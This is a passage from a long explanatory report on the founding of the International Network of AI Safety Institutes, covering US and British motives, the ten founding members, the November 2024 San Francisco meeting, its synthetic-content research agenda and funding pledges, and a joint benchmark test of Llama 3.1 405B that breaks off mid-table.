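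All of this could justify a national institute alone. The case for an international network is that developers sell the same model in many countries. A hospital in Japan has more reason to trust a test if Japan's own institute understands how the testers ran it.

Other governments could easily accept the argument that safety would help sell more AI, even if they disagreed about regulation. Clara Chappaz, France's AI minister, said in San Francisco that the coming Paris summit would treat safety "as a tool to build confidence in this technology". Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary in May 2024, had argued that countries could unlock AI's full potential only if they managed its risks.

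### A direct line to the EU AI Office

CSIS suggested the most calculating of the American motives, though no US official stated it in these terms. Its argument starts with Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which required the EU AI Office to have codes of practice ready by 2 May 2025. The codes would set out how developers of the most powerful models, those trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps), should identify, assess, manage and report "systemic" risks. Almost all of these developers were American.

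The office therefore had to work out quickly what good safety practice looked like for mostly American companies. CSIS argued that the office, which represented the EU in the network, might borrow from the members' work if that work matured in time. In that case, by helping to develop the network's methods, the United States would also help shape what Europe asked of American firms. CSIS added that even if the office wrote its codes alone, the network would still give the United States "a direct line of communication" to it.

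Kelly came closest to endorsing this in her July interview. Allen mentioned that the EU AI Office enforces binding rules, and said it would really help US companies if countries measured things the same way. Kelly answered, "Absolutely." She was agreeing that common measurement would help US companies, which is little evidence of whether that was a reason for building the network.

The argument has two problems. The United States could already reach the office through their bilateral dialogue. The network also first met in late November, a little over five months before the deadline, and ten new bodies were unlikely to agree on methods for the most dangerous models in that time. The network did have one advantage over the dialogue, because a method that Canada, Japan and Britain also accept looks less like American lobbying.

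CSIS discloses at the end of the paper that Microsoft's support made it possible. Microsoft develops and sells AI in Europe, and it had signed the October letter to Congress. The funding doesn't make the argument wrong, and anyone can check the text and deadline of Article 56, but it is a reason to look for what the paper leaves out. CSIS considers what incompatible rules cost companies but not how European rules might protect people. A paper with a different funder might have described the direct line as something for Europeans to worry about.

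### Keeping the British lead

British ministers were open about wanting to lead. In the UK Government's release of 21 May 2024, Rishi Sunak said that "the UK has led global efforts" on AI, called Britain's institute "the first of its kind" and said that "numerous countries followed suit". Donelan went further, saying that Britain had "spearheaded the global movement on AI safety" since Bletchley and that "other nations followed this call to arms" when she announced the institute. She described work with other countries through the network as "capitalising on this leadership".

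Sunak, who would lose a general election a little over six weeks later, had a strong incentive to present the summit as a British success, but his government had also backed that claim with substantial funding. The Centre for Future Generations compared the UK institute's initial £100 million with $10 million for the American institute. Those figures overstate the gap because the American sum was for a single year. CSIS estimated the British budget at about £50 million ($65 million) a year, which is still six and a half times the American amount.

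Britain also moved closer to the companies. On 20 May 2024, the day before the leaders adopted the Seoul Statement, it announced that its institute would open an office in San Francisco, according to Dods Political Intelligence's *AI Seoul Summit Rundown*. Greenberg (2024) reported for the news site DIGIT that the office was open by September.

British ministers also wanted other countries to copy the institute, though they mostly expressed this as pride that some already had. In the May release, the government described the network as bringing together public bodies "similar to the UK's AI Safety Institute". The British institute released much of its testing work as open source through Inspect, its software for evaluating models, and Kelly said that the Americans had been able to build on it. Free software is a good way to spread a method because the institutes that use it end up testing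 in a similar way without having to negotiate.

Other governments copied Britain less consistently than Donelan implied. The EU and Singapore had given the work to existing bodies, and each government decided for itself what its institute was for. The United States had announced its institute within a week of Sunak's announcement, so it had little time to follow Britain's example.

### Partners for British testers

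It is reasonable to infer that Britain's dependence on American companies gave it a further motive. By 2024 Britain had one of the strongest public testing teams in the world, but American companies made most of the leading models. Even Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, has an American parent. The British institute depended on these companies' goodwill for access to their models.

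In August, Kelly said that her institute had "a unique role because these are American companies", while acknowledging that the British were already testing models. Each institute had something to offer the other. The British had evaluations and experience, and had already shared results from tests of an Anthropic model with the Americans, who were still negotiating their own agreements with the companies. The Americans had the backing of the national security agencies in the developers' home country, and could expect the companies to engage with them.

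The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November is the best evidence that this trade worked. But it came from cooperation between two institutes that already had an agreement. The test does not explain why Britain needed a network of ten, because Kenya or Australia could not help Britain get access to American models. Some of the companies told the Centre for Future Generations that they had chosen the UK institute because it did the best work. The centre calls this anecdotal, but if it is true, Britain gained more access by being good at testing than through diplomacy.

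The other members were useful to Britain because they gave its methods more users and could test things that it could not easily test alone, such as how a model behaves in Korean or Swahili.

### What the Labour government said

Labour, which took office in July 2024, had promised in its manifesto to introduce binding regulation for companies developing the most powerful models. Sunak had put off such regulation. The Centre for Future Generations thought the change might weaken the institute's relationships with those companies, or might just make their voluntary promises legally binding.

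Under Labour, the UK government still claimed a leading role in the network. In *UK to bring global AI developers together ahead of AI Action Summit* (2024), published on 19 September, it wrote that Britain had "continued to play a global leadership role in developing the growing international network". It also repeated that Britain had launched the first institute, and added that other nations had since "raced" to set up their own.

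That release mainly announced a British conference. The day before, the United States had announced that the network would meet in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November. Britain would hold its conference in the same city on 21 and 22 November, with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, as co-host. The British event had a different subject. Companies would discuss the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul, which set out how they would handle the most severe risks. It was sensible to hold both events while the experts were in town, and the timing also gave Britain its own summit follow-up in the week the United States launched the network.

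Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, was more modest when he told the House of Commons about the launch. He called Britain "a founding member", according to Streetguide's *Frontier AI Safety* (2024), a copy of the parliamentary record. But when another Labour MP asked how the government was working with leading AI countries, including the United States and China, he said the British institute "is the first safety institute". He then mentioned an international review of the science, with expertise from 30 countries, but didn't mention China, although Britain had invited it to Bletchley a year earlier.

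Labour changed the plan for regulating companies at home but left Sunak's aims for the network more or less as they were. In January 2025 a Treasury minister wrote in UK Parliament's *FST letter on AI governance* of Britain's "global leadership on AI governance" through its institute and its links with institutes abroad, and said that the government intended to make the institute a statutory body, with a basis in law. In July 2025 Lord Vallance, the science minister, told the House of Lords that it was important for the institute to work with its counterparts around the world, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). By January 2026 a minister could describe Britain as the network's co-ordinator, according to Westminster Brief.

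### Sharing scarce experts

Both governments wanted to avoid duplicate work, and there is less reason to doubt this motive than the others. Kelly said in July that spending on AI safety was a fraction of spending on AI development, so the institutes should not be "duplicating functions". In August she said that Britain could offer evaluations, Canada research on reducing risks, and Singapore its work on authenticating content. NIST's fact sheet for the launch also listed less duplication among the network's benefits. According to CSIS, the more established institutes had only about 20 to 30 staff each, and most members' annual budgets were around $10 million.

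CSIS called the expected benefit "economies of scale", meaning that the cost of each piece of work falls when more people can use it. A simple example with invented numbers shows how this would work. Suppose five institutes want to know whether a new model can help a hacker. Writing a good test takes 20 weeks of staff time and running it takes 4. If each institute works alone, the total is:

5 × (20 + 4) = 120 weeks

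If one institute writes and runs the test, and each of the other four spends 2 weeks checking the results, the total is:

20 + 4 + (4 × 2) = 32 weeks

The group saves 88 weeks, minus the time it spends agreeing on the test. When the next model comes out, the tests already exist, so the group saves only 8 weeks, because five separate runs would take 20 weeks and one run with four checks would take 12. Nearly all of the benefit in this example comes from writing the test once. This helps the network, because institutes can share a test much more easily than confidential findings about an unreleased model. Anyone who downloaded Inspect already had some of this benefit.

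The 2-week check depends on the institutes trusting each other's methods. Otherwise each has to rerun the test itself. Details that look trivial can change a result completely. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a hacking task on each attempt. It will succeed about 20% of the time at an institute that allows one attempt, but about 89% of the time at an institute that allows ten independent attempts and counts any success, because the chance of failing all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Someone reading the two reports would think they were about different models. The network's first joint test, in 2024, had this kind of problem, and NIST reported that small differences in method could affect the results.

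Some duplication is worthwhile. When two institutes with their own experts both find that a model's safeguards are weak, as the British and American institutes did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the finding is more convincing than either result alone. Repeated tests are also a network's best way of catching mistakes.

Economies of scale also require institutes to specialise, and governments had not agreed on who would do what. CSIS thought it was too early to assign responsibilities, since most institutes were only months old. It also warned that sharing the work equally could make collaboration more expensive if every member tried to lead a project before being ready to do so. For the time being, it wanted the American, British and Singaporean institutes to take on more, and newer members to contribute in more specialised ways.

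### Two governments in the lead

The two governments agreed on most matters of substance. Both wanted common testing methods and less duplicated work, and both presented safety as good for innovation. Neither wanted the network to regulate anyone.

Both countries claimed a leading role in the network. Kelly said in July that the United States was the clear leader in AI innovation and could be "an equal leader in AI safety". She said that hosting the first meeting in San Francisco "really speaks to the U.S. leadership role". At the launch, GovTech reported, Raimondo said the strength of American companies gave the country an "obligation to lead" on safety. The US institute became the network's first chair. Two months before the launch, Britain had claimed a "global leadership role" in developing the network.

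Analysts were also divided over leadership. European analysts at the Centre for Future Generations expected the British institute to remain the leader because it had started early, had the most money and had hired well. They thought the American institute could become important if it secured long-term funding and support from both parties. CSIS, in Washington, argued that the United States should aspire to lead but should earn the position with staff and money "rather than merely insisting on leading". By that standard, Britain had the stronger claim in 2024. The US government had asked Congress for an extra $47.7 million for its institute and related AI work, but Congress had not yet approved it when CSIS published its paper.

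The competition did little harm at this stage, and the Centre for Future Generations thought it had helped, because governments that wanted influence over AI had set up institutes to gain it. Neither country could have led very effectively without the other. The United States had most of the companies, but its institute was new and had a small budget. British testers were more experienced, but their work depended largely on American companies.

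## Who were the founding members, and how were they chosen?

The ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The US government named them on 18 September 2024, when it announced the San Francisco meeting, where they launched the network two months later. The EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, took the EU's seat. That is why the network's mission statement of 21 November lists the Commission instead of the EU (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

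The US government gave no criteria for choosing the ten members in either of its announcements, and the members gave none in their mission statement. Shortly before the meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), wrote in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that the network had no formal procedure for deciding who was eligible. They thought the network was better understood as a gathering of separate bodies than as a body in its own right.

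The closest thing to a membership rule was the US Department of Commerce's statement in September that experts would come from each member's safety institute "or equivalent government-backed scientific office". Many countries had a scientific office of some kind, so this doesn't explain why these ten were chosen and others weren't. As the host, the US government most likely decided whom to invite, perhaps after talking to the British, who shared the organising work. Neither government described how it drew up the list, so this is an inference from who did the organising.

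### From eleven signatories to ten members

Nine of the eleven signatories of the Seoul Statement became members, all except Germany and Italy. Kenya also joined, although it had not signed. CSIS had counted Germany and Italy as potential members until the September announcement. It wrote that the announcement confirmed that Kenya "would instead be the final member" for the time being.

Nothing in the announcement suggests that there were only ten places, though "instead" makes this sound like a swap. The US government called the ten "initial members", which Adan and colleagues read as a hint that it wanted more members.

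Germany and Italy would still be represented through the EU delegation, though neither would attend in its own right, according to Elmgren and Guest in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, an article from the week of the launch. On that basis, the ten members covered 35 countries: the 27 in the EU and eight others. France was represented both by its own delegation and by the EU's.

It is hard to explain why Germany and Italy were not founding members. EU representation doesn't account for it, because France was also represented by the EU and still had its own seat. Nor does the lack of an institute, because Australia and Kenya joined without one. The Centre for Future Generations left Australia, Canada, Germany, Italy and South Korea out of its survey of institutes because these signatories had announced so little about their plans, yet Australia, Canada and South Korea became members.

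France may have earned a separate seat because two of its public research bodies had announced an AI model evaluation programme in May, or because it would host the next AI summit in February 2025, which the San Francisco meeting was supposed to prepare for. Germany and Italy may also have been content to work through the Commission rather than seek their own seats.

The Seoul signatories had included every country in the G7, a group of large, rich democracies. The network looked less like an extension of the G7 because it included Kenya but not Germany or Italy.

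### What the members brought

According to the Atlantic Council's list, only half of the members had a working AI safety body by mid-2024. Australia and Kenya had not yet said whether they would set one up. CSIS and the Centre for Future Generations provide most of the known information on the bodies' hosts and funding.

| Member | Body in November 2024 | Host | Set up or announced | Staff or budget |
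|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | No institute | None | None | None |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Several existing organisations | Announced April 2024 | C$50 million over five years |
| EU | AI Office, through its AI safety unit | European Commission | Early 2024 | €46.5 million to set up the office; about 50 staff expected in the unit |
| France | Evaluation programme, no official institute | Inria and LNE, two public research bodies | Announced May 2024 | Unclear |
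| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | February 2024 | Unclear |
| Kenya | No institute; special envoy on technology | None | Envoy appointed March 2024 | None |
| South Korea | AI safety institute, still hiring | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Announced May 2024 | Unclear |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre | Nanyang Technological University | 2022; safety role from early 2024 | S$50 million set-up grant in 2022 |
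| United Kingdom | AI Safety Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | November 2023 | About £50 million a year |
| United States | US AI Safety Institute | NIST | Announced November 2023 | $10 million for 2024/25 |

Specialists disagreed about whether France had an institute when the network was founded in November 2024. Elmgren and Guest counted it among the countries that did, while CSIS said the French programme was not yet called an institute. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) later dated the announcement of France's institute to January 2025. That fits CSIS's account and means France became a founding member about two months before it announced its own institute.

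The budget figures are hard to compare because some cover one year, some cover several years and others are one-off grants. Canada's C$50 million was spread over five years, which comes to C$10 million a year, or roughly US$7 million. That is a little under the $10 million that CSIS found typical, and about a ninth of Britain's £50 million a year. The EU and Singapore figures were set-up money, and the Centre for Future Generations could not say how much of Singapore's 2022 grant was left.

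Staff numbers varied less. The more established institutes each had 20 to 30 people, most of them technical experts, and CSIS expected the EU's safety unit to reach about 50. The British institute grew much larger, with more than 100 full-time staff in 2025, according to Singer and colleagues. A team of 25 can run a few evaluations a year or write some guidance, but it would struggle to also send people to meetings on every topic the network might take up.

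CSIS also thought that the host organisation would affect what each member was good at. NIST writes technical standards. Britain's institute is inside a ministry, close to policymakers. Researchers run the host bodies in South Korea and Singapore, so those institutes could draw on laboratories and universities.

A new institute could usually move faster than one built out of an older body. Britain's team published its first progress report 81 days after its founding, according to the Centre for Future Generations. But starting from an existing body didn't always mean a slow start. Singapore built on testing work from 2019 and had already red-teamed a frontier model.

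### How a country could join without an institute

The members described themselves in the mission statement as "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices that facilitate AI safety and evaluation". Australia, France, Kenya and the EU AI Office qualified under the second part of that description. An office needed a government mandate for this work, but it did not need a particular name or any experience testing models.

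This wording is a little looser than September's, which called for an "equivalent government-backed scientific office". Kenya's special envoy on technology is a diplomat with a government mandate, but his post is hard to describe as a scientific office. The EU AI Office is mainly a regulator, and Elmgren and Guest thought it had almost no focus on research. No published draft shows whether the members changed the wording for this reason. They later called their institutes and offices "technical organisations", a term that fit Britain much better than Kenya.

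Australia and Kenya had not yet established safety institutes, according to Elmgren and Guest, but TIME wrote that the network included institutes from all nine countries.

Australia had no institute, but its national science agency, CSIRO, was investing A$2.2 million a year in research on the risks of synthetic content, according to NIST. Synthetic content is text, images, audio or video that AI has generated or altered. This was useful scientific work on one of the meeting's main topics.

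Letting countries join early was sensible because a government still deciding whether to set up an institute could learn from others before it hired anyone, and would be more likely to choose compatible methods. But membership told outsiders very little about what a member could do, so a company that wanted to know which members could test its model would have had to check each one.

### Kenya

Kenya was the only African member and the only member that had not signed the Seoul Statement. But its minister joined the Seoul summit's session on 22 May 2024 and adopted the wider ministerial statement with 26 other countries and the EU. According to the text published by "The World and Japan" Database, the ministers wanted more joint research with developing countries to strengthen those countries' skills in designing and using AI, and encouraged developing countries to take part in shared efforts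 on AI.

This gave the organisers a reason to invite a developing country, but no particular reason to choose Kenya, because Nigeria, Rwanda, India and Indonesia had adopted the same text.

One difference was that Kenya had a senior official whose job was to attend meetings like this. President William Ruto appointed Philip Thigo as special envoy on technology in March 2024. In *What Kenya gets right on AI governance*, Opoku wrote that no other African country had created such a post before, and saw the network seat as part of a "deliberate, strategic positioning" by Kenya. He was presenting Kenya as a model for the rest of Africa, which gave him a reason to see the seat as planned. Other reports do describe an active envoy. The Standard's *Kenya's tech envoy named to 2025 Apolitical global AI leaders list* credits Thigo with a key role in the United Nations' first AI resolution, in 2024,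 and with leading work on Kenya's first national AI strategy.

Thigo represented Kenya in San Francisco. In *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*, a report by the public broadcaster KBC, he said that the safe use of AI "requires a strong international ecosystem". He expected the network to help address critical challenges, share knowledge and "avoid fragmented governance that could hold back innovation".

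These are the best-documented Kenyan reasons, but they aren't specific to Kenya. In the American fact sheet for the launch, NIST called for "a robust international ecosystem" and hoped to address pressing challenges and avoid a "patchwork" of governance "that could hamper innovation". Thigo's version follows it almost point by point. He may have believed all of it, but the overlap suggests he was repeating the hosts' message, and his account reveals little about what Kenya hoped to gain.

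He was more specific well after the launch, when he said in The Standard's *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules* that Kenya was moving "from being merely a user to a creator of technology". He was commenting on Kenya's AI diplomacy in general, but the remark gives a believable motive for joining. A country that imports nearly all of its advanced AI has little control over how developers test it, and a seat in the network offered some influence over the methods for little commitment. Prestige mattered too. Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch* called joining a "historic step" and stressed that no other African nation was in the group.

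The US government never explained why it chose Kenya, so its motive must also be inferred. In September it said that all members recognised the importance of sharing the benefits of AI "equitably around the globe". That claim would have sounded odd from the Seoul signatories alone, since all were rich and none was in Africa. The members were also about to promise in the mission statement to involve countries at every level of development, and it helped to have at least one developing country among them.

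CSIS argued that bringing in developing countries early might reveal risks that the existing members and their companies had missed. Kenya could help with this because Kenyans use models in languages and circumstances that a tester in London might not think to try. An institute with Kenyan staff would be better able to supply that knowledge than a single envoy, so Kenya's contribution depended largely on whether it later set one up.

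Kenya's membership made the network only slightly more global. It still had no members from Latin America, South Asia or the Middle East, although ministers from Chile, Mexico, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had adopted the ministerial statement in Seoul. Elmgren and Guest noted that some people saw safety institutes as an "Anglo invention" even with Singapore and Kenya in the network. They pointed out that the official Japanese name of Japan's institute is the English words "AI Safety Institute" spelled out in Japanese characters, and that its logo looks much like the British one.

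### The only regulator

CSIS went through the members' public statements and found nine kinds of work that the bodies did or planned to do. Seven were common to most of them:

- research on safety tools
- developing evaluation tools
- testing AI systems
- publishing standards and guidelines
- sharing research and guidance with the public
- forming groups of outside experts
- promoting safety guidelines abroad

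The other two jobs were encouraging innovation at home and investigating breaches of domestic rules. Only the EU AI Office had the job of investigating breaches, because it enforces the EU's AI Act.

The office's powers mattered most for sharing information. Suppose a developer voluntarily lets the US institute test an unreleased model, expecting help fixing any problems, and the testers find that its safeguards fail. If they share the result with the whole network, it also reaches the office, which enforces the law on the same company in Europe. The developer then has good reason to insist on secrecy or refuse the next test.

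Adan and colleagues anticipated this problem. They expected companies to want control over who received their information, partly because the members' regulatory powers varied, citing the EU AI Office as an example. They also thought that companies shared information with the American and British governments largely because the companies were located in those countries and felt pressure from their governments, which the network as a whole could not apply. They advised leaving access to unreleased models to individual institutes for the time being.

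That is probably the right advice for confidential findings, although members without their own access would still rely on what the Americans and the British chose to pass on. It doesn't apply to most of what the network could share. Adan and colleagues listed testing software, definitions of an AI incident and lessons from setting up an institute as low-risk, and a regulator can receive any of these without alarming a company.

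Through the office, the EU could also build a testing method the members agreed on into its code of practice for developers, whereas the other nine members could only recommend it. CSIS thought the United States would value a direct line to the office for this reason. For a smaller member with no developers of its own, the code was one of the few ways the network's work might affect what companies had to do.

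The Centre for Future Generations doubted that the office could do both jobs. It wrote that the Commission had designed the office to carry out the AI Act and had given it safety institute duties only when the network was announced. It also saw a tension between enforcing rules and earning companies' trust. By early September 2024, 104 days after the launch date the centre uses, the office had no chief scientist and no head of its AI safety unit. The US institute had hired Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, as its head of AI safety within 74 days. The centre suggested that the office should perhaps focus on regulation and leave the scientific work to a new European institution.

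Slow hiring is weak evidence that the design was wrong, since a new office inside a large bureaucracy would probably have hired slowly whatever its duties. The centre's point about trust is stronger because more staff would not fix that problem.

### A small group or an open one

CSIS asked whether the network should remain "a closed group of high-capacity countries" or admit anyone who wanted to join. It favoured opening up because AI risks cross borders and a larger group could build wider agreement on methods. Ten members can discuss a technical problem and reach agreement fairly quickly, but every new member makes that harder, including those with no experts to contribute to the work.

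CSIS proposed an entry test in which a country would have to show that it could contribute, for example by having a minimum level of expertise and capacity. Other countries could cooperate through partnerships between the network and larger organisations such as the OECD or the G20. However, the network had already admitted two countries with no institute, and Kenya in particular might have failed the test. A government turned away in 2025 could have objected that Kenya had not faced the same test.

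Adan and colleagues preferred to let more countries in but give them different rights. They proposed three tiers:

| Tier | Who would qualify | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with an established institute or an equivalent national body | Vote, lead working groups and use all shared resources |
| Associate | Countries whose government work on AI safety is just beginning | Join working groups, use some resources and watch decisions without a vote |
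| Observer | Other countries, international organisations, universities and companies | Join particular projects and give expert advice |

Core members would also have duties, such as hosting meetings and maintaining strong cybersecurity, since they could see everything the network shared. The proposal had precedents in bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering.

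Membership tiers handle the problems of expansion better than a single entry test does. A country with two interested officials could join one working group on, say, testing models in its own language, without gaining a vote on everything else or access to sensitive files. Adan and colleagues suggested trying out new participants on short projects first, so that if the cooperation went badly, it would end with the project. They also noted that not every country needed its own institute, since a regional one could represent several.

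Adan and colleagues wanted companies' expertise in some working groups but worried that companies would gain too much influence. They proposed giving companies observer status at most, with no place in groups that set the network's priorities. They also suggested admitting only companies that kept their voluntary safety commitments, which would give companies another reason to honor those commitments.

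The proposal's main difficulty was that the founding list already existed, and tiers would have been much easier to introduce before September than afterwards. Under the proposal's criteria, Kenya and Australia would probably have become associates without a vote, weeks after the US government had named them as members alongside Britain and Japan. For Kenya, whose government was proud of being a founding member, that would have been a public demotion. Adan and colleagues acknowledged that some participants might be disappointed by their formal status.

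The tiers would also have given the organisers more choices with China, which was not a member. Elmgren and Guest reported that it was not invited to San Francisco as a country. In September, ABC News carried a remark by Gina Raimondo about which scientists might come, and Adan and colleagues took it as a hint that she might invite individual Chinese researchers. *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025), an article from DigiChina, a Stanford University project, says that individual Chinese experts joined some of the meetings, but it does not identify the experts or the meetings. The reasons for China's absence as a country are unclear. DigiChina reported private speculation that Chinese agencies had been slow to agree on an institute, that the organisers wanted only "like-minded" partners, and that Beijing feared setting one up and then not being invited. China had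 no official counterpart to the institutes until February 2025, when a coalition of existing research bodies launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in Paris. The lack of an institute can't be the whole explanation, because Kenya and Australia joined without one. American rivalry with China probably played a part, but no public document confirms it.

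## What happened at the San Francisco convening?

The ten members met for the first time on 20 and 21 November 2024 and launched the network. They announced the results of a small joint test, a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI, and a research agenda on synthetic content, with more than $11 million pledged to support the agenda. Most of this was ready before the meeting opened. The two days were mainly for collecting comments from outside experts and planning the work up to the next AI summit, in Paris in February 2025.

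The US Departments of Commerce and State hosted the meeting on 20 and 21 November at the Golden Gate Club in San Francisco's Presidio park. Euronews' *AI experts and officials gather to discuss safety amid Trump administration uncertainty* (2024) names the venue, and NIST's September announcement and ANSI's notice after the event both give those dates. CSIS's advance paper on the network gives the wrong days. Donald Trump had won the presidential election two weeks before the meeting, so the officials hosting it knew they would leave office in January.

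### Who came

GovTech reported hundreds of participants from government, industry and academia. Axios' *AI's global safety dance* (2024) reported officials from more than a dozen countries, more than the network's nine member countries. The additional officials were probably the "scientists from non-Network governments" whom NIST expected, though neither source names their countries.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was the most prominent company speaker. IBM, Apple and Salesforce also sent people. One panel brought together Kenya's envoy Philip Thigo, Hong Yuen Poon of Singapore's digital ministry, Lucilla Sioli of the EU AI Office and Seth Center of the US State Department, according to photo captions in Arab News' *US gathers allies to talk AI safety*.

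In *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*, Jackson (2024) also reported that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, was in the audience. This may be a mistake, because GovTech's list of speakers includes Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, an AI adviser to Newsom, but not the governor.

### A working meeting with a public opening

The US government called the event a "technical working meeting". At such a meeting, specialists discuss unfinished work and try to improve it, whereas leaders at a summit usually adopt a text that officials have already negotiated, as they did in Seoul. The European Commission's *Fostering global AI safety* (2024) lists three tracks for the San Francisco meeting: synthetic content, the testing of foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses), and risk assessment. The agenda also covered how to run the network.

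The event still had some features of a summit. Wednesday opened with a keynote from Gina Raimondo, followed by panels and recorded messages from senators. The technical sessions came later and, according to Axios, dealt with the difficulty of testing systems that even their creators don't fully understand. Press accounts cover the speeches in much more detail than these sessions, so it is hard to judge how much difference the experts made.

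Jackson wrote that the institutes would have to show progress on testing by the Paris summit so that discussions of regulation could move forward. The official documents contain no such requirement. NIST wrote only that members would discuss priorities and a roadmap for the period up to the summit and beyond.

### The research agenda on synthetic content

The U.S. AI Safety Institute had been preparing this topic for at least a month. In a 17 October notice, *Frontier Research on Mitigating Risks from Synthetic Content*, it asked funders and researchers to take up the subject, citing harms including AI-generated child sexual abuse material, fraud and impersonation.

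In November, the members announced a joint agenda with three research priorities: the security of existing "digital content transparency" techniques, new techniques of this kind, and safeguards that stop models from producing harmful content. Transparency techniques help people find out where content came from. They include watermarks, which are signals hidden in images or text, and metadata, which is information attached to a file about its origin and edits.

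After taking comments at the meeting, the members published a longer version, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Research Agenda on Risks from Synthetic Content*. It is organised around four questions:

- how to evaluate and improve the safeguards built into models
- how to evaluate current transparency techniques
- how synthetic content is spreading, and what it and the techniques for labelling it do to public trust
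- what other approaches could support or improve those techniques

The third question goes furthest beyond the November priorities. Comments at the meeting may have prompted it, although the US institute had already asked for social science research in October.

The agenda is most useful where it describes specific failures. Existing text watermarks do not survive translation. Early research suggests that detection software is more likely to label an English essay as AI-written if its author learned English as a second language. Some goals also conflict. A watermark that is hard to remove is better at identifying AI content, but if it carries personal information, others can use it to track people without their consent.

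Australia and Canada led this work, according to the *Research agenda on risks from synthetic content* from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The final version does not bind any member, and each still chooses its own research. It names nine of the ten members as supporters. The exception is the United States, which had chosen the topic as a priority for the meeting and pledged money towards it.

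### Where the "more than $11 million" came from

NIST announced "a total of more than $11 million" without showing the sum. One year of each pledge produces that figure:

| Funder | Pledge | One year, US$ million |
|---|---|---|
| USAID, the US foreign aid agency | $3.8 million in the current fiscal year | 3.80 |
| CSIRO, Australia's national science agency | A$2.2 million a year | 1.42 |
| South Korea | $1.8 million a year for four years | 1.80 |
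| Knight Foundation | $3 million, no period given | 3.00 |
| AI Safety Fund | $1 million, no period given | 1.00 |
| Omidyar Network | $250,000 in 2025 | 0.25 |
| Total | | 11.27 |

Counting all four years of South Korea's pledge adds $5.4 million, for a total of $16.67 million. The headline figure left out that future money, but it included USAID's pledge, which was for "safe and responsible AI" in the countries it worked with and only partly for research on synthetic content. CSIRO "is investing" its share, which suggests the spending had already begun. New money for synthetic content alone was probably well below $11 million.

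None of the pledges was to the network itself. The list of pledges includes only three of the ten members, and not Britain, whose institute had by far the largest budget.

USAID's pledge was the largest for a single year, at about a third of the total, although South Korea promised more over four years. Most of the USAID money probably never arrived. On 20 January 2025, two months after the announcement, Trump ordered a review of foreign aid and cut off the funds "almost overnight", as Fortune (2025) reported. On 10 March, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government was cancelling 83% of USAID's programmes. Bloomberg Law's *AI Early Warning for Disease, Famine at Risk in USAID Tear-Down* (2025) found that several AI projects had been cut, including one with the Mozilla Foundation to teach responsible computing in Kenya and other countries. According to Aspen Digital's *Reimagining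 AI in the Wake of USAID* (2025), the agency officially closed on 1 July, three months before the fiscal year ended.

These reports do not mention the $3.8 million, and no known public record shows that it was paid. USAID could have spent some of it before the freeze, or the project could have been among the roughly 1,000 that the State Department took over. If none of it was paid, the one-year total was $7.47 million.

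There is better evidence that the AI Safety Fund acted on its pledge. Its backers include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *AI Safety Fund*, a page from the Frontier Model Forum, those companies' industry group. The fund asked for proposals on synthetic content, biosecurity, cybersecurity and the evaluation of AI agents, and has since awarded more than $5 million to 11 grantees, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. That sum covers all of these subjects, so it doesn't confirm that $1 million went to synthetic content.

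### One model, three sets of testers

For the second topic, the members presented a test that the US, UK and Singapore institutes had run on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in October and November 2024. Staff from the three institutes met every week to coordinate. Anyone could download the model, so the institutes did not need a company's permission to test it or share what they found.

The members published their results in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. They used three public benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for comparing models:

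| Benchmark | Task | Published results from |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school maths word problems | US, UK, Singapore |
| SQuAD2.0 | Questions about a text, some of which the text cannot answer | US, UK, Singapore |
| MMMLU | Questions in 14 languages | US |

The first of these tests grade-school maths, though NIST's fact sheet used the broader label "general academic knowledge". SQuAD2.0 tests for closed-domain hallucination, which happens when a model is supposed to answer from a given text and makes something up instead. The model should recognise when the text doesn't contain the answer.

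These benchmarks were poor tests of danger. The members acknowledged that at least two were probably "saturated", meaning that leading models already scored near the top. But the members wanted to find out whether three institutes would get the same score for the same model, not to learn anything new about Llama's safety.

In the maths test, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step before answering. The US and Singapore teams even used the same examples, but the US team recorded a score of 96.4% and the Singapore team 89.9%.

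To find out why, the teams exchanged code and logs and read the model's answers together. They traced the differences to two settings. One was the parsing, in which software extracts the final answer from the model's text. If a model writes "18 dollars" and the software recognises only "18", a correct answer can count as wrong. The other was the limit on response length. A low limit can cut the model off before it finishes its reasoning and gives an answer.

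After the teams fixed the code, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. The share of answers marked wrong fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so more than 60% of the apparent errors had come from the test rather than the model. Britain scored 94.8%, slightly below the other two, perhaps partly because its team had not used the same worked examples.

In the reading test, the teams varied their methods on purpose. They reported an F1 score, which combines precision (how much of what the model gave was right) with recall (how much of the right answer it gave):

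F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model with 90% precision and 60% recall would score 72%, a bit less than the ordinary average of 75%, because the formula penalises a weakness in either one.

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
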